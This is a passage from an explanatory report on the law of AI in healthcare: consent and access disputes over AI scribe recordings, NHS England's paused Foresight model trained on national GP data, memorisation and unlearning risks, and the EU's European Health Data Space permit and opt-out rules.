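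Ohio also generally requires only one party's consent, so the family suing Dayton Children's probably needs to show more than an undisclosed recording. This makes the allegation about training important.

California courts also have to decide whether a vendor counts as a third party to the conversation. If the software only records for the hospital, the vendor is arguably an extension of the hospital. Under the rival "capability" test, a vendor is a third party if it can use the conversation for its own purposes. According to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025), Judge Susan Illston chose the capability test in August 2025 and let claims proceed over an AI system that takes pizza orders by phone. Holland & Knight reports that another court took the same approach to Invoca, a company that analyses business phone calls.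 A contract that lets a scribe vendor reuse recordings could therefore strengthen a patient's claim in California, even if the reuse is lawful under HIPAA.

In the hospitals' defense, the CMIA has an exception for companies that process medical data or provide administrative services to healthcare providers, and a scribe vendor could plausibly qualify. Hospitals may also point to general privacy notices or a doctor's passing remark as evidence of consent, though Alston & Bird expects the plaintiffs to reply that such notices are too vague to cover a recording. Ordinary informed-consent law, which requires doctors to explain the risks of treatment, is unlikely to help patients. Gerke and Simon conclude that it probably doesn't require doctors to mention a scribe, because taking notes is not a treatment.

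### Asking for consent

Most of the dispute over recording would disappear if clinicians reliably asked for permission. Abridge suggests a short script in which the doctor says the tool will record the conversation to help write the note, explains that this lets the doctor pay more attention to the patient, and asks, "Is that okay with you?" UC San Diego Health, which uses a competing scribe called Nabla, says it gets written consent once a year and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit. Kaiser Permanente says it also asks the people accompanying a patient. Their agreement matters where the law requires everyone in a conversation to consent to recording, because a husband who describes his wife's symptoms is taking part in it.

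Sara Geoghegan, the EPIC lawyer who warned about OpenAI's terms, told Sisson that hospitals should ask for this consent separately from other paperwork, ask more often than once every 10 years, and let patients withdraw it.

Patients who are asked for consent to recording may not choose freely. Gerke and Simon analyse a hypothetical patient, XY, who has declined recording on a form because XY wants to ask about using cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms, which XY suspects are causing new symptoms. At the visit, an assistant remarks that "most patients consent". The doctor admits to relying on the tool and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in and doesn't ask about the drugs, so the hospital obtains consent but the doctor misses the most useful information of the visit.

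Gerke and Simon think the pressure to consent is worst for people who defer to doctors or cannot easily find another one. They suggest a short video about the tool's benefits and risks, with staff available to answer questions. This won't help much if the clinician has no workable way to write a note without the scribe. XY's form promised that refusal would not affect care, but nobody at the clinic knew how the visit would proceed if the patient refused.

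### What a vendor may do with recordings

Patients rarely see the contract that governs a vendor's reuse of their recordings. Under HIPAA, the contract can let the vendor use identifiable recordings to provide the service and for its own "proper management and administration". It is debatable whether that phrase covers improving a commercial product. It is safer for the vendor to get the hospital's permission to de-identify the data, because HIPAA does not restrict training on de-identified data.

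De-identifying a recording takes more work than deleting a name from a form because a voice can identify its owner, and HIPAA's safe harbor method lists voice prints among the identifiers to remove. Gerke and Simon write that the vendor can either alter the voice with specialised software or destroy the audio and keep a de-identified transcript. Destroying the audio is simpler, but it removes the best means of finding errors in the transcript, and a doctor who later doubts the note has only memory to check it against. The transcript can still contain clues to the patient's identity, and the vendor may keep it, along with any model trained on it, after the audio is gone.

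In 2020 Abridge said it had trained its models on 10,000 hours of transcribed conversations, de-identified and from "fully informed and consenting patients". Sisson could not establish whether the company now trains on conversations from the hospitals it serves, and Abridge did not respond to a request for comment. The Sutter complaint alleges reuse for "model improvement" only "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they suspect something but cannot yet prove it. If the suits reach discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, the contracts may show whether the allegation is true.

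Patients will have trouble finding the answer on their own. Abridge states in its privacy policy that it signs a separate agreement with each client, and it refers patients to their provider's privacy notice. Sisson found that the notice on Sharp's website was dated 14 April 2003.

### The Vancouver Clinic recording

In March 2026, Gail Renee Raphael met with her primary care doctor at The Vancouver Clinic, in Washington State, for the last time, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* During the telehealth visit, they discussed the doctor's failed attempts to find her a rheumatologist, and at the end the doctor withdrew from her care. An AI scribe called DAX had recorded the visit. Raphael asked for the audio, the clinic refused, and she sued.

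Washington's health information act gives patients a right to examine and copy their recorded health information, and providers must respond within 15 working days. A provider may refuse if it reasonably concludes that the information exists "solely" for administrative purposes, for litigation, or for internal reviews of quality or of colleagues' work. On 7 August 2026 the Clark County Superior Court ruled that this exception covers DAX audio. As quoted in Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, the court took "administrative purpose" in its ordinary sense, "for the internal operation or use of an institution", and found that helping physicians prepare a written record qualified.

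The American Medical Association and two Washington State associations, one for physicians and one for hospitals, had supported the clinic. They compared the audio to dictation and handwritten jottings, which help a doctor produce the record but are not part of it. They argued that only the final note reflects the physician's professional judgement and guides care. They also warned that a ruling for Raphael would give patients a right to a new kind of temporary, machine-made material.

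The comparison with dictation is fair for a draft note, which is a first attempt at the doctor's own account. It is weaker for the audio, which also contains the patient's side of the conversation and can show what the doctor missed or chose not to write down.

The word "solely" could also cause trouble for clinics if a vendor keeps the recording to train its models, because the clinic would have to argue that commercial product development is part of its own internal administration. The ruling, as Henry reports it, was based on the use of the audio to prepare notes, so it doesn't settle that question. As a trial court decision, it also doesn't bind judges in other cases, but it is one of the first on the subject and other clinics will probably cite it.

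This seriously affects patients who dispute a note. If the diabetic woman lived in Washington and her note said forty units of insulin when the doctor had said fourteen, she could ask the clinic to correct it. The clinic could refuse if it believed the note was accurate, and she could then add a statement of disagreement to her record. The recording would show which dose the doctor said, but the clinic could decline to play it. If she sued for an injury, she could ask for the audio in discovery, which is separate from a records request, but the medical associations want to protect it there too, and by then it might have been deleted. If her clinic's vendor deleted audio after a month, and the clinic took the full 15 working days (three weeks) to answer her first request, she would have about a week left to start a dispute.

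### Time saved and errors missed

The best-supported benefit of scribes is that clinicians spend less time writing. One study that Alston & Bird cites found that scribes saved a median of 2.6 minutes of documentation per appointment and cut after-hours work on records by 29.3%. At 20 appointments a day, that would save about 52 minutes.

Providence (2026), a large health system based in Washington State, reports more modest results in *JAMA Network Open*. The study draws on usage data from July 2023 to March 2025 for 1,547 clinicians who used Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, nearly two-thirds of them in primary care. Time spent on notes during clinic hours fell soon after clinicians adopted the tool, and after-hours work declined more gradually. The study included only clinicians who used the scribe in at least 25 encounters in a month, so it shows little about those who tried it and gave up.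 Clinicians were not randomly assigned to the tool, so other changes at Providence could account for part of the improvement.

Clinicians at Providence also recorded slightly more relative value units, the measure of medical work on which many US payments depend, without seeing more patients. Providence treats this as higher productivity. The figures can't show whether the scribe captured work that doctors used to do without recording it or produced fuller notes that justify higher charges for the same visit. The Sutter complaint lists better "capture of billable medical services" among the hospitals' motives.

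Evidence on accuracy is much thinner. The Providence study measured time and productivity, not whether the notes were correct. Gerke and Simon explain that a model may invent statements, mistranscribe accents that were rare in its training data, or distort a conversation when summarising it, but they do not give an error rate. Without one, a hospital cannot tell whether the time saved is worth the added mistakes, or whether the scribe makes fewer mistakes than a tired doctor typing notes in the evening. The number of edits doctors make is a poor substitute, because a doctor may leave a draft unedited without having read it. A hospital's AI committee could measure accuracy properly by having someone compare a sample of recordings with the signed notes before the vendor deletes the audio.

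For now the main safeguard is the clinician's signature, and Saucedo's complaint gives a reason to doubt that it works. If his account is true, his note falsely stated that he had consented to recording, and he noticed the error himself. The doctor could have caught it without the audio by reading the sentence and recalling whether anyone had asked him. The allegation is unproven, and a standard line about consent is easier to skim past than a drug dose.

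A signature is a better check when the clinician reads the draft soon after the visit and when the software lets the clinician replay the audio behind a sentence, as Nakamura and colleagues suggest. Both take time, which the hospital bought the scribe to save. A clinician who checks every dose against the audio may lose much of the 2.6 minutes saved. If the clinician signs without reading, the hospital keeps all the time saved, but the clinician may still have to answer for an error in a malpractice case.

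Gerke and Simon recommend showing patients their AI-drafted notes through online portals and telling them how to request corrections, but they warn hospitals against making patients feel responsible for catching errors. Patients are well placed to spot a false statement about what they said or agreed to, but much less likely to notice a wrong dose of a drug they have never taken.

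## Foresight: training a generative model on 57 million English patients' records

Foresight is a generative AI model that researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London trained on the de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. NHS England, the body that runs the health service there, kept the records and the model inside its own secure data environment, so no company held either. The dispute is about whether the project had the authority to use the data. Family doctors (GPs) supplied part of it for Covid research, and their representatives say they did not know it was being used to train an AI. NHS England paused the project in mid-2025, and it remains paused.

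### Predicting the next medical event

The first version learned from far fewer patients. *Foresight* (2022) describes training it on free-text notes from two London hospital trusts, one of them a mental health trust, and a public dataset of critical care patients from Boston. One program gathered the notes, another converted them into standard medical codes, and the model learned from the codes. The national version uses data that is already coded and includes no clinicians' notes.

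Suppose the woman with type 2 diabetes were a patient in England. The model would receive her history as a sequence of codes, in date order, for events such as a diagnosis, a prescription, a Covid vaccination and a hospital admission. During training it would learn to predict each code from the earlier ones, as a language model learns to predict the next word. The trained model could then estimate her chance of a heart attack, or generate a possible sequence of future events for her, one at a time.

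According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data ran from November 2018 to December 2023 and contained over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types. The team's poster, *Foresight-SDE*, instead gives totals of 51 million patients and 13 billion events. The science news site ZME Science reports that the team built Foresight on Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, and used eight national datasets.

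The researchers' main argument for using everyone's records is that smaller samples leave people out. Chris Tomlinson, the lead researcher at UCL, gave the examples of "minority groups and rare diseases, which are often excluded from research" in *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, an announcement from NIHR UCLH BRC, the hospital research centre that supported the project. A condition that affects one person in 100,000 would appear about 15 times among the 1.5 million patients used for the first version, and about 570 times among 57 million. The team hoped to identify high-risk groups early enough to treat them, forecast demand for services and simulate clinical trials.

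NHS England also set strict technical limits. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but could not see the data, the model or its outputs. NHS staff had to check any result before it left the environment. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at the University of Oxford, welcomed the controls, according to pharmaphorum's *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'*.

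### From Covid research to a paused project

The NHS began collecting the GP data in 2020 under a legal direction that allowed only Covid purposes. The data covers the entire coded GP history of every patient in England who has not opted out, according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by the privacy campaign group medConfidential. That year the NHS also approved a heart disease and Covid project run by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). The centre's own board then allowed other projects to run under that approval, more than 100 by medConfidential's count. Foresight started in 2023.

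NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), another research centre behind the work, announced the national model on 7 May 2025. Within weeks, the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA, the doctors' union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected and asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the College, said GPs wanted to be sure that data "isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP (2025)). By early June NHS England had agreed to a pause while its data protection officer reviewed the project, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*.

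An NHS England spokesperson quoted in Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) defended the process, saying that the researchers worked under a data sharing agreement that a GP advisory group had reviewed. But MedConfidential found that the group discussed the umbrella project in June 2020 and July 2021, before work on Foresight began, and that the AI model does not appear in the group's published minutes. The GPs' representatives may therefore have reviewed the agreement without hearing about the model.

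In June 2025 NHS England withdrew HDR UK's power to approve projects and sent the pending projects to its independent Advisory Group for Data. MedConfidential says the group at first declined to support most of them. HDR UK never submitted Foresight to the group.

The ICO was already investigating a BMA complaint when medConfidential sent its own on 6 July 2025. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, HDR UK told the regulator that NHS England had made all the decisions, and the ICO accepted that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller. The campaign group says this finding removed the basis of the complaint, and that the ICO also found the project had not followed NHS England's rules. The ICO does not appear to have published its report, and it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*,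 2025). The fullest public account of the outcome therefore comes from a complainant openly hostile to HDR UK.

In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, which had not been peer reviewed. They had trained several versions of the model, one of them on the full dataset, and had begun measuring its predictions. NHS England suspended their access before they had asked to take any results out of the environment. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential asks what evidence supported the enthusiastic claims of May 2025, when two cabinet ministers praised the project. NHS England still writes that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", but no published result supports this. The suspension is one reason for the lack of results, so their absence doesn't show that the model fails.

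### Was it Covid research?

Under the UK GDPR's purpose limitation rule, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. The rule treats scientific research as compatible when researchers apply suitable safeguards, which favours Foresight. But the direction under which the GP data was collected allowed only Covid purposes, so the project also had to count as Covid research.

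The researchers' slides, *UK AI 2025*, state that the data was available only for Covid-related research. They have a reasonable case that Foresight qualified, because the preprint describes tests on direct and indirect Covid outcomes. An indirect outcome could be a heart attack after an infection, or a cancer found late because of a lockdown. To predict such events, a model needs to learn about much more than Covid.

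Critics point to the announcement, which promised general predictions of hospitalisation, heart attacks and new diagnoses and mentioned the Covid restriction only near the end. NHS England's case study lists uses "beyond COVID-19-related research" among the team's future aims.

A conventional study has a fixed question, so a reviewer can check it against the permission. Foresight has learned 40,000 types of event and can be used to answer questions about almost any illness, so whether its use stays within Covid research depends on what people ask it after training. A reviewer would need to approve the training and then each use, but neither step went through the NHS's usual process.

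### Who was the controller?

As Ali (2026), a trainee GP and academic in London, explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, each GP practice is the controller of its own patients' records, and its partners are legally accountable for how the practice shares them. Once practices had sent copies to the NHS under the 2020 direction, NHS England controlled those copies. GPs could feel responsible to patients for the data when they no longer decided how it was used.

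MedConfidential rejects the ICO's finding about HDR UK. Whether a body is a controller depends on what it decides, whatever its contracts call it. HDR UK's written procedure let its board approve, reject or attach conditions to projects. The first contact listed in the preprint for access to the data is also an HDR UK address.

The contact address is weak evidence that HDR UK was a controller, because a controller can ask another organisation to handle enquiries. The board is stronger evidence. HDR UK could argue that it was using authority delegated by NHS England, but NHS England's public register stated that the agreement did not allow sub-licensing. If HDR UK chose the projects but was not a controller, NHS England was accountable for choices it did not make.

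### De-identified records and opt-outs

An NHS England spokesperson at first said that because the training data was anonymised, "it is not using personal data and GDPR would therefore not apply", according to the news site DESIblitz. But the NHS had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code, a process called pseudonymisation, and ICO guidance treats pseudonymised data as personal data.

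MedConfidential gives the example of a woman with three children. The NHS removes the children's birthdays, but the dates of her maternity care stay in her record, and the combination of dates is almost certainly unique. Anyone who knows the dates could find her and read every other diagnosis linked to her code. The secure environment makes such a search unlikely but doesn't make the data anonymous. The ICO's finding that NHS England was the controller supports this view, because only personal data has a controller.

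Patients in England can opt out of data sharing in two main ways. A GP opt-out stops the practice from sharing their record for anything except care, and a national data opt-out covers confidential information across the health service. Foresight excluded people with a GP opt-out but included those with only the national one. NHS England said this was because the data was de-identified. MedConfidential accepts that the NHS could also lawfully set aside the national opt-out for Covid work during the pandemic. If Foresight was not really a Covid project, that exception does not apply, and NHS England has only the weaker argument about de-identification.

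### Testing a model for memorised patients

Even lawful training may leave patient data inside the finished model. MedConfidential's Sam Smith said that Foresight "almost certainly has patient data embedded in it". The group also noted in its complaint that the project had not assessed how it would prove otherwise.

Researchers can test for memorisation by giving the model the first part of a training record and comparing its continuation with what actually happened. A match alone proves little, because a model that predicts an eye examination after a diabetes diagnosis may only have learned what usually follows diabetes. A correct prediction of a rare, unrelated psychiatric diagnosis is much stronger evidence of memorisation. Researchers therefore repeat the test on patients whose records the developer kept out of training. If the model does much better on the training patients, it has probably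 memorised some of their records. Researchers also vary how much of the record they include in the prompt, because a real attacker would rarely start with a full chart.

Ordinary language models memorise some of their training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues checked 1,800 candidate outputs from OpenAI's GPT-2 and found more than 600 that reproduced the model's training data, including passages that appeared in only one document.

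Medical image generators can copy even more of their training data. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025) trained generators on medical scans and judged that the models had memorised about 37% of the patient data, and that about 69% of the synthetic images were copies of real patients' scans. Copying is more likely with small datasets, and theirs were tiny compared with Foresight's, so these figures don't apply to Foresight.

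*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), by Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, is closer to Foresight because it tests a model trained on coded health records. Testers could extract more about a patient when they already knew more. The researchers argue that a test should measure what an attacker would gain. An attacker who needs a dozen of a patient's laboratory results to extract one more learns very little, but extracting an HIV diagnosis from a few facts would be a serious breach.

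Foresight's national dataset makes this harder to dismiss, because models tend to memorise unusual records, and people with rare diseases, whom the whole-population approach aims to help, have the most unusual ones. Outsiders can't test Foresight because NHS England keeps it inside a secure environment. That protects patients, but it also means that nobody has publicly confirmed or refuted Smith's claim. NHS England could let independent testers work inside the environment and publish only their checked results.

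### When the model itself is personal data

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, that regulators must judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it directly and the chance of obtaining such data by asking it questions are both "insignificant". Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

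If a model trained unlawfully still contains personal data, the original breach can affect the lawfulness of later uses, and a regulator can order the developer to delete the training data or the model itself. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to claim anonymity, and the European Data Protection Board expects them to document the evidence for it.

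In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data can be personal for an organisation that can trace it to people, but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of doing so. By the same reasoning, Foresight might be personal data when NHS England holds it but not when a hospital can only get predictions from it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar approach to the GDPR.

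Neither the Board's opinion nor the judgment binds the UK, but the ICO has also said that AI models may contain personal data. In October 2026 the ICO secured data protection improvements from ten of the largest developers of general-purpose models, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026).

### Why one patient is hard to remove

If the woman with diabetes opts out after Foresight has trained on her record, NHS England can leave her out of future data, but only retraining the model without her record would be sure to remove the record's influence. The researchers would have to retrain it again as other patients opted out.

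Developers can prepare for deletions by dividing patients into groups and training a separate model on each. When a patient withdraws, the developer retrains only the model for that patient's group. This saves computing power, but each model is trained on fewer cases of every rare disease, which defeats Foresight's main purpose in using national data.

Other "unlearning" methods adjust the finished model so that it stops producing particular information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Models adjusted with methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. When the researchers compressed these models by storing each parameter less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%, which showed that the methods had mostly hidden the information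 rather than removed it.

She might not be able to demand deletion anyway, because the UK GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for public health and for research that erasure would seriously impair. MedConfidential proposes never letting such models leave the secure environment and releasing only findings that a reviewer can check, for example that a drug helps one group of patients more than another. This would avoid most of the erasure problem, since the NHS could delete the model when the study ended. But it would rule out running the model in real time on individual patients, as the preprint proposes.

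### Control of GP records

In February 2026 the government loosened the Covid-only limit with new directions that let NHS England also share the pandemic GP data with approved studies whose participants have given explicit consent (NHS England, 2026). The studies include UK Biobank, which has 500,000 volunteers. Practices must supply the data by law, and NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research Service* names NHS England as the controller.

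HDR UK's *Linking GP data for consenting research participants is gamechanger* (2026) argues that GP records capture the earliest signs of disease, long before many patients reach hospital. medConfidential (2026) calls the directions allowing this linkage a broken promise and claims that the health secretary can now reuse any patient's GP data as he likes. But the directions are much narrower, since they require consent. They wouldn't have covered Foresight, which was trained on the records of 57 million people without their explicit consent.

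The Health Bill of May 2026 proposes a Single Patient Record that would show clinicians and patients one history combining GP, hospital, mental health and social care records. At present, GP partners decide what to share and set the terms in data sharing agreements. Ali agrees that joining up records can be invaluable for a patient's care, but objects that the plan would move control from clinicians to politicians.

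Central control also has advantages, because one national body can apply the same rules everywhere and a minister answers to Parliament. In 2024 a government-commissioned review described central access to GP data for research as England's "highest data priority".

Katie Bramall, who chairs the BMA's GP committee in England, said in May that it had taken no part in discussions about who would see the record, for what purposes, or which company would run it (BMA (2026)). Hospital doctors can already view GP records, so she wants the government to explain why it needs another system. She also wants patients to be able to see in the NHS App who has opened their record and why.

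The choice of company worries Ali because US law can compel American firms to hand over data they store in Britain. Palantir, a US company that also works for military and intelligence agencies, already runs a £330 million NHS platform that links hospital data. In September 2026 the health innovation minister, James Frith, told MPs that mistrust of Palantir was leading patients to opt out of data sharing. About 60,000 more had opted out in four months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*). That is only about one person in a thousand, but if mistrust is more common in some communities than others, opt-outs will gradually make the data less representative, and models trained on it will serve those communities less well.

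## The European Health Data Space: permits to use patient records for AI

The Foresight dispute arose because nobody could point to a decision that clearly allowed the NHS to train an AI on its Covid data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) requires a public body to make that kind of decision in advance. It creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS), which will give patients in the EU more control over their records and let researchers and companies apply for permits to analyse records for purposes such as training AI. Patients will be able to opt out of this use. The regulation came into force in March 2025, but its main provisions don't apply until March 2029.

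### What patients gain over their own records

If the woman with type 2 diabetes lives in an EU country, her hospital normally has a month under the GDPR to answer a request for her record. The European Health Data Space regulation will let her see the main parts online, free of charge, as soon as the hospital has registered them. She will be able to download them in a common European format and send them to a doctor in another EU country, whose system must be able to read them. A country may delay access to some results, such as a terminal diagnosis, until a clinician can explain them.

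The patient can ask online to have the entry of forty units of insulin corrected. She can also add her own comments, which the system marks as hers, but she can't change what a clinician wrote. A log will show her which clinicians opened her record, when, and what they read, going back at least three years. The list of disclosures that patients can request under HIPAA leaves out this kind of access.

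A patient may also hide parts of her record, such as her psychiatric history, from clinicians, who will not see that anything is missing. Clinicians may be able to override this when her life is at risk, and the log will record it. The secrecy protects her from awkward questions, but a doctor who doesn't know that the chart is incomplete won't know to ask about a medicine missing from it. The regulation addresses this risk by having patients warned of it before they restrict access.

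### A company applies for hospital records

A Spanish company, for example, might want to train a model that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that hospitals write when patients go home. It would need the notes from many hospital stays and the final letter for each. The company would apply for this data to Spain's health data access body instead of negotiating with each hospital. Every EU country must designate a public authority of this kind by March 2027.

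Once the body issues a permit, the hospitals have to supply the records. The duty applies to public hospitals, private clinics, research organisations and makers of wellness apps, but individuals and very small firms are generally exempt. If the company also wanted French and Italian records, it could send one application for all three countries, and each country's body would decide on its own data.

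The company must name everyone who would see the records and explain what it wants to do, what benefit it expects and how it will prevent misuse. The body supplies anonymised data unless the company shows that it needs more. The company has a good argument for needing more, because the model must learn how the notes from each stay lead to its letter, and anonymising thousands of narratives would remove much of the clinical detail. If the body agreed, it would release pseudonymised records, and only the body or a trusted third party would hold the key.

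Training AI is a permitted purpose when it is part of health research that contributes to public health or to safe, high-quality care and aims to benefit patients or health professionals. Research under the regulation includes privately funded product development. The company could argue that clearer letters prevent medication mistakes after patients go home, but it would find it harder to justify a tool that only sped up billing.

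The regulation forbids the company from using the records for advertising, for developing harmful products such as tobacco, or for decisions that disadvantage people, such as raising their insurance premiums or refusing them a job. These bans apply to the records obtained under the permit, so they may not stop an insurer from later adapting the finished model to analyze its own customers' files, though other laws might.

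The company also has to respect ethical rules in national law, but a country can't use those rules to bring back a general requirement for patients' consent. Countries may set stricter conditions for genetic and other molecular data, biobanks and wellness apps.

The body has three months to decide on a complete application. The hospitals then have three months to deliver the records, and the body normally has two more to make them available. The process could take eight months, or 14 if the body used both available three-month extensions. A hospital that its government has designated as a "trusted" data holder can assess applications for its own data, but the body still makes the final decision.

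The body must publish each application and must publish the permit or the refusal with its reasons within 30 working days of each decision. If England had used such a system, GPs' representatives could have read about Foresight before the researchers trained it.

### Training inside a secure environment

The permit sets which records the company may use, for what purpose, and for how long. It can last up to ten years and be extended once, by up to ten more. The company's engineers would work in what the regulation calls a secure processing environment, the same idea as the NHS's secure data environment. The environment would log what each person did. The body must arrange regular audits and delete the records within six months of the permit's expiry.

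The regulation also settles in advance who the data controller is, a question that divided NHS England and medConfidential. The hospital is the controller when it hands over the records, and the access body is the controller when it prepares them. The company is the controller for the training, with the access body as its processor. A patient who suspects misuse therefore knows which organisation to challenge at each stage.

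If the engineers notice something important about a patient's health, such as an abnormal result that nobody followed up, they must tell the access body. The body tells the hospital, which informs the patient or their doctor under national law, unless the patient has asked not to know.

### Can the trained model leave?

The company can take only non-personal data out of the environment, and the access body must check every download. The regulation's chapter on secondary use doesn't say how this rule applies to a trained model.

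A model may have memorised some patients' notes, and the regulation allows companies to publish only anonymous results. The European Data Protection Board's case-by-case test of anonymity therefore fits the regulation better than treating every file of parameters as free of health data. The company could argue that its file contains no health data and leaves the access body nothing to check, but assuming that the test applies is safer for the company, which could face the highest level of fine for taking personal data out. A cautious company would test its model for memorisation before asking to download it, and the access body would need staff who could judge the tests. Discharge summaries are a demanding case because they are free text, whereas Foresight learned only from codes.

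The lawmakers probably expected some models to leave the secure processing environment, since they required access bodies to report how many AI applications developers had built with the data. A model that drafts letters is of little use unless hospitals can run it on their wards, so medConfidential's proposal to keep such models permanently inside the environment would suit a research study much better than a letter-drafting tool.

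The European Commission, the EU's executive, must set technical requirements for the environments by 26 March 2027 and could use them to answer the question. If it doesn't, national bodies may reach different conclusions about the same model. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR could also affect the answer, because the Health Data Space regulation relies on GDPR definitions. If the proposal is adopted, a company without the key to the coded records might more easily argue that neither the records nor the model are personal data in its hands.

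### Fees and fines

The access body can charge the company for handling the application and preparing the data, and can pass on the hospitals' costs of compiling it. Universities, public bodies and very small firms may get a discount. Fees must be in proportion to these costs, so hospitals can't use them to sell records at a profit or claim a share of the company's revenue. Public hospitals shouldn't charge for the cost of originally collecting the data. The regulation's preamble expresses the hope that the research will lead to products at "affordable and fair prices", but the chapter on secondary use doesn't limit what the company charges hospitals for the finished tool.

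A company that uses the records for a forbidden purpose, tries to identify patients or extracts personal data can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are halved for most lesser breaches. The access body can also revoke the permit and ban the company from the system for up to five years. Hospitals that deliberately withhold data can face daily penalties. Patients can complain to the access body and claim compensation for harm.

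In Bovens's terms, the access body is a forum with real power over the company. Its power over public hospitals is less certain, because each country decides whether to allow fines on its public authorities. The access body also has to both promote and police the use of health data. The regulation requires countries to prevent conflicts of interest between these roles, for example by separating the staff who assess applications from those who prepare the data.

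### The right to opt out and its limits

The diabetic woman can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can change her mind later. Her choice applies only to permits that the access body issues afterwards. If she opts out the day after the Spanish company gets its permit, the company may keep using her records until the permit expires, which could be ten years later. Removing the influence of her records from a trained model would also be difficult.

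Her opt-out also has no effect on a dataset if the holder can no longer tell which records in it are hers. Countries may pass laws that let public health bodies, or organisations working for them, use the records of people who have opted out. This exception covers official tasks and research "for important reasons of public interest", and applies only when the applicant can't get the data another way in time. The Spanish company could not use this exception for a commercial product of its own.

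The opt-out covers only secondary use under the regulation, which doesn't affect agreements that hospitals and companies make directly with each other. This limit is less visible but may matter more. A hospital could still share records with the company by contract if the GDPR and national law allowed it. A patient who had opted out might reasonably believe that she had prevented this.

### Opt-out or consent?

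The main argument for an opt-out is that it produces more complete data. People who volunteer for research tend to be healthier and better off than those who don't, so a model trained only on volunteers may work less well for the patients who need it most. An opt-out also gives researchers more records, which matters for rare diseases. The EU defines a rare disease as one that affects at most five people in 10,000, or up to 5,000 people in a country of ten million. If 5% of those 5,000 opted out, researchers would have about 4,750 records. If the country asked for consent instead and a quarter agreed, they would have 1,250.

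England's experience suggests that few people opt out in ordinary times but that many will if they lose trust. In the summer of 2021, more than a million people registered for the national opt-out after the government announced a plan to collect GP records for research and planning. The total rose to about three million, roughly one patient in twenty. Opt-outs rose much less in 2026, during the controversy over Palantir.

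The case against an opt-out is that silence is poor evidence of agreement. Some patients never hear about the choice, and others can't work out how to make it, so a low opt-out rate may reflect ignorance as much as approval. Some people would share their records with a university studying diabetes but not with a company building a product, and the regulation does not require countries to offer that choice. medConfidential argues that in England, patients' choices "are being worked around rather than honoured".

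Asking for consent for every project would be slow, and few patients would want dozens of requests a year. Letting patients choose between public and commercial research would be much easier, and would probably keep some people in the dataset who would otherwise opt out entirely. By March 2033, the Commission must evaluate how the opt-out has affected research, public health and fundamental rights.

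### When each part applies

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | The regulation formally applies; countries must have named their access bodies, and the Commission must have set rules for secure environments and standard permit forms |
| 26 March 2029 | Patients' rights over summaries, prescriptions and records of dispensed medicines; permits for secondary use of most data, including hospital records |
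| 26 March 2031 | Patients' rights over scans, test results and discharge reports; secondary use of genetic, clinical trial and some other data |
| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can apply to join the secondary-use network |

In the example, from 2029 the Spanish company could train its model on the woman's discharge report, but her new right to see that report online does not start until 2031. Until then, she would have to rely on the GDPR or whatever access her own country provides.

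### The UK Biobank listings

UK Biobank, which is outside the EU's rules, shares its 500,000 volunteers' health data with approved researchers. In April 2026 sellers listed participants' de-identified data on online platforms abroad, which shows a risk of relying mainly on vetting people before they get access.

*闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), from the Chinese news organisation Caixin, reports that the leak through Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba, has been traced. UK Biobank plans to reopen access in stages. It will more thoroughly check the identity, qualifications and data management ability of researchers and institutions, watch more actively for violations, and punish any it finds.

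All the participants had volunteered, so the resource already used the consent model that critics of the EHDS prefer. Participants could decide whether their data went into the resource, but they had no control over copies that had left it.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the incident to argue that oversight should continue after researchers get access. On this view, the problem is the movement of data beyond the reach of the people who approved its use, rather than data sharing, commercial involvement or international research as such. Inoue wants technical safeguards such as secure environments and logs, but also institutions that are accountable for what happens to the data later.

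The EHDS addresses the immediate weakness, because its users never receive a copy of the records. A dishonest employee could still photograph a screen, but would find it much harder to take 500,000 records, and the logs would help investigators. Fines and bans also give companies a reason to supervise their staff. Better vetting at UK Biobank can't fix this weakness on its own, since a researcher may pass every check and then lose control of a file.

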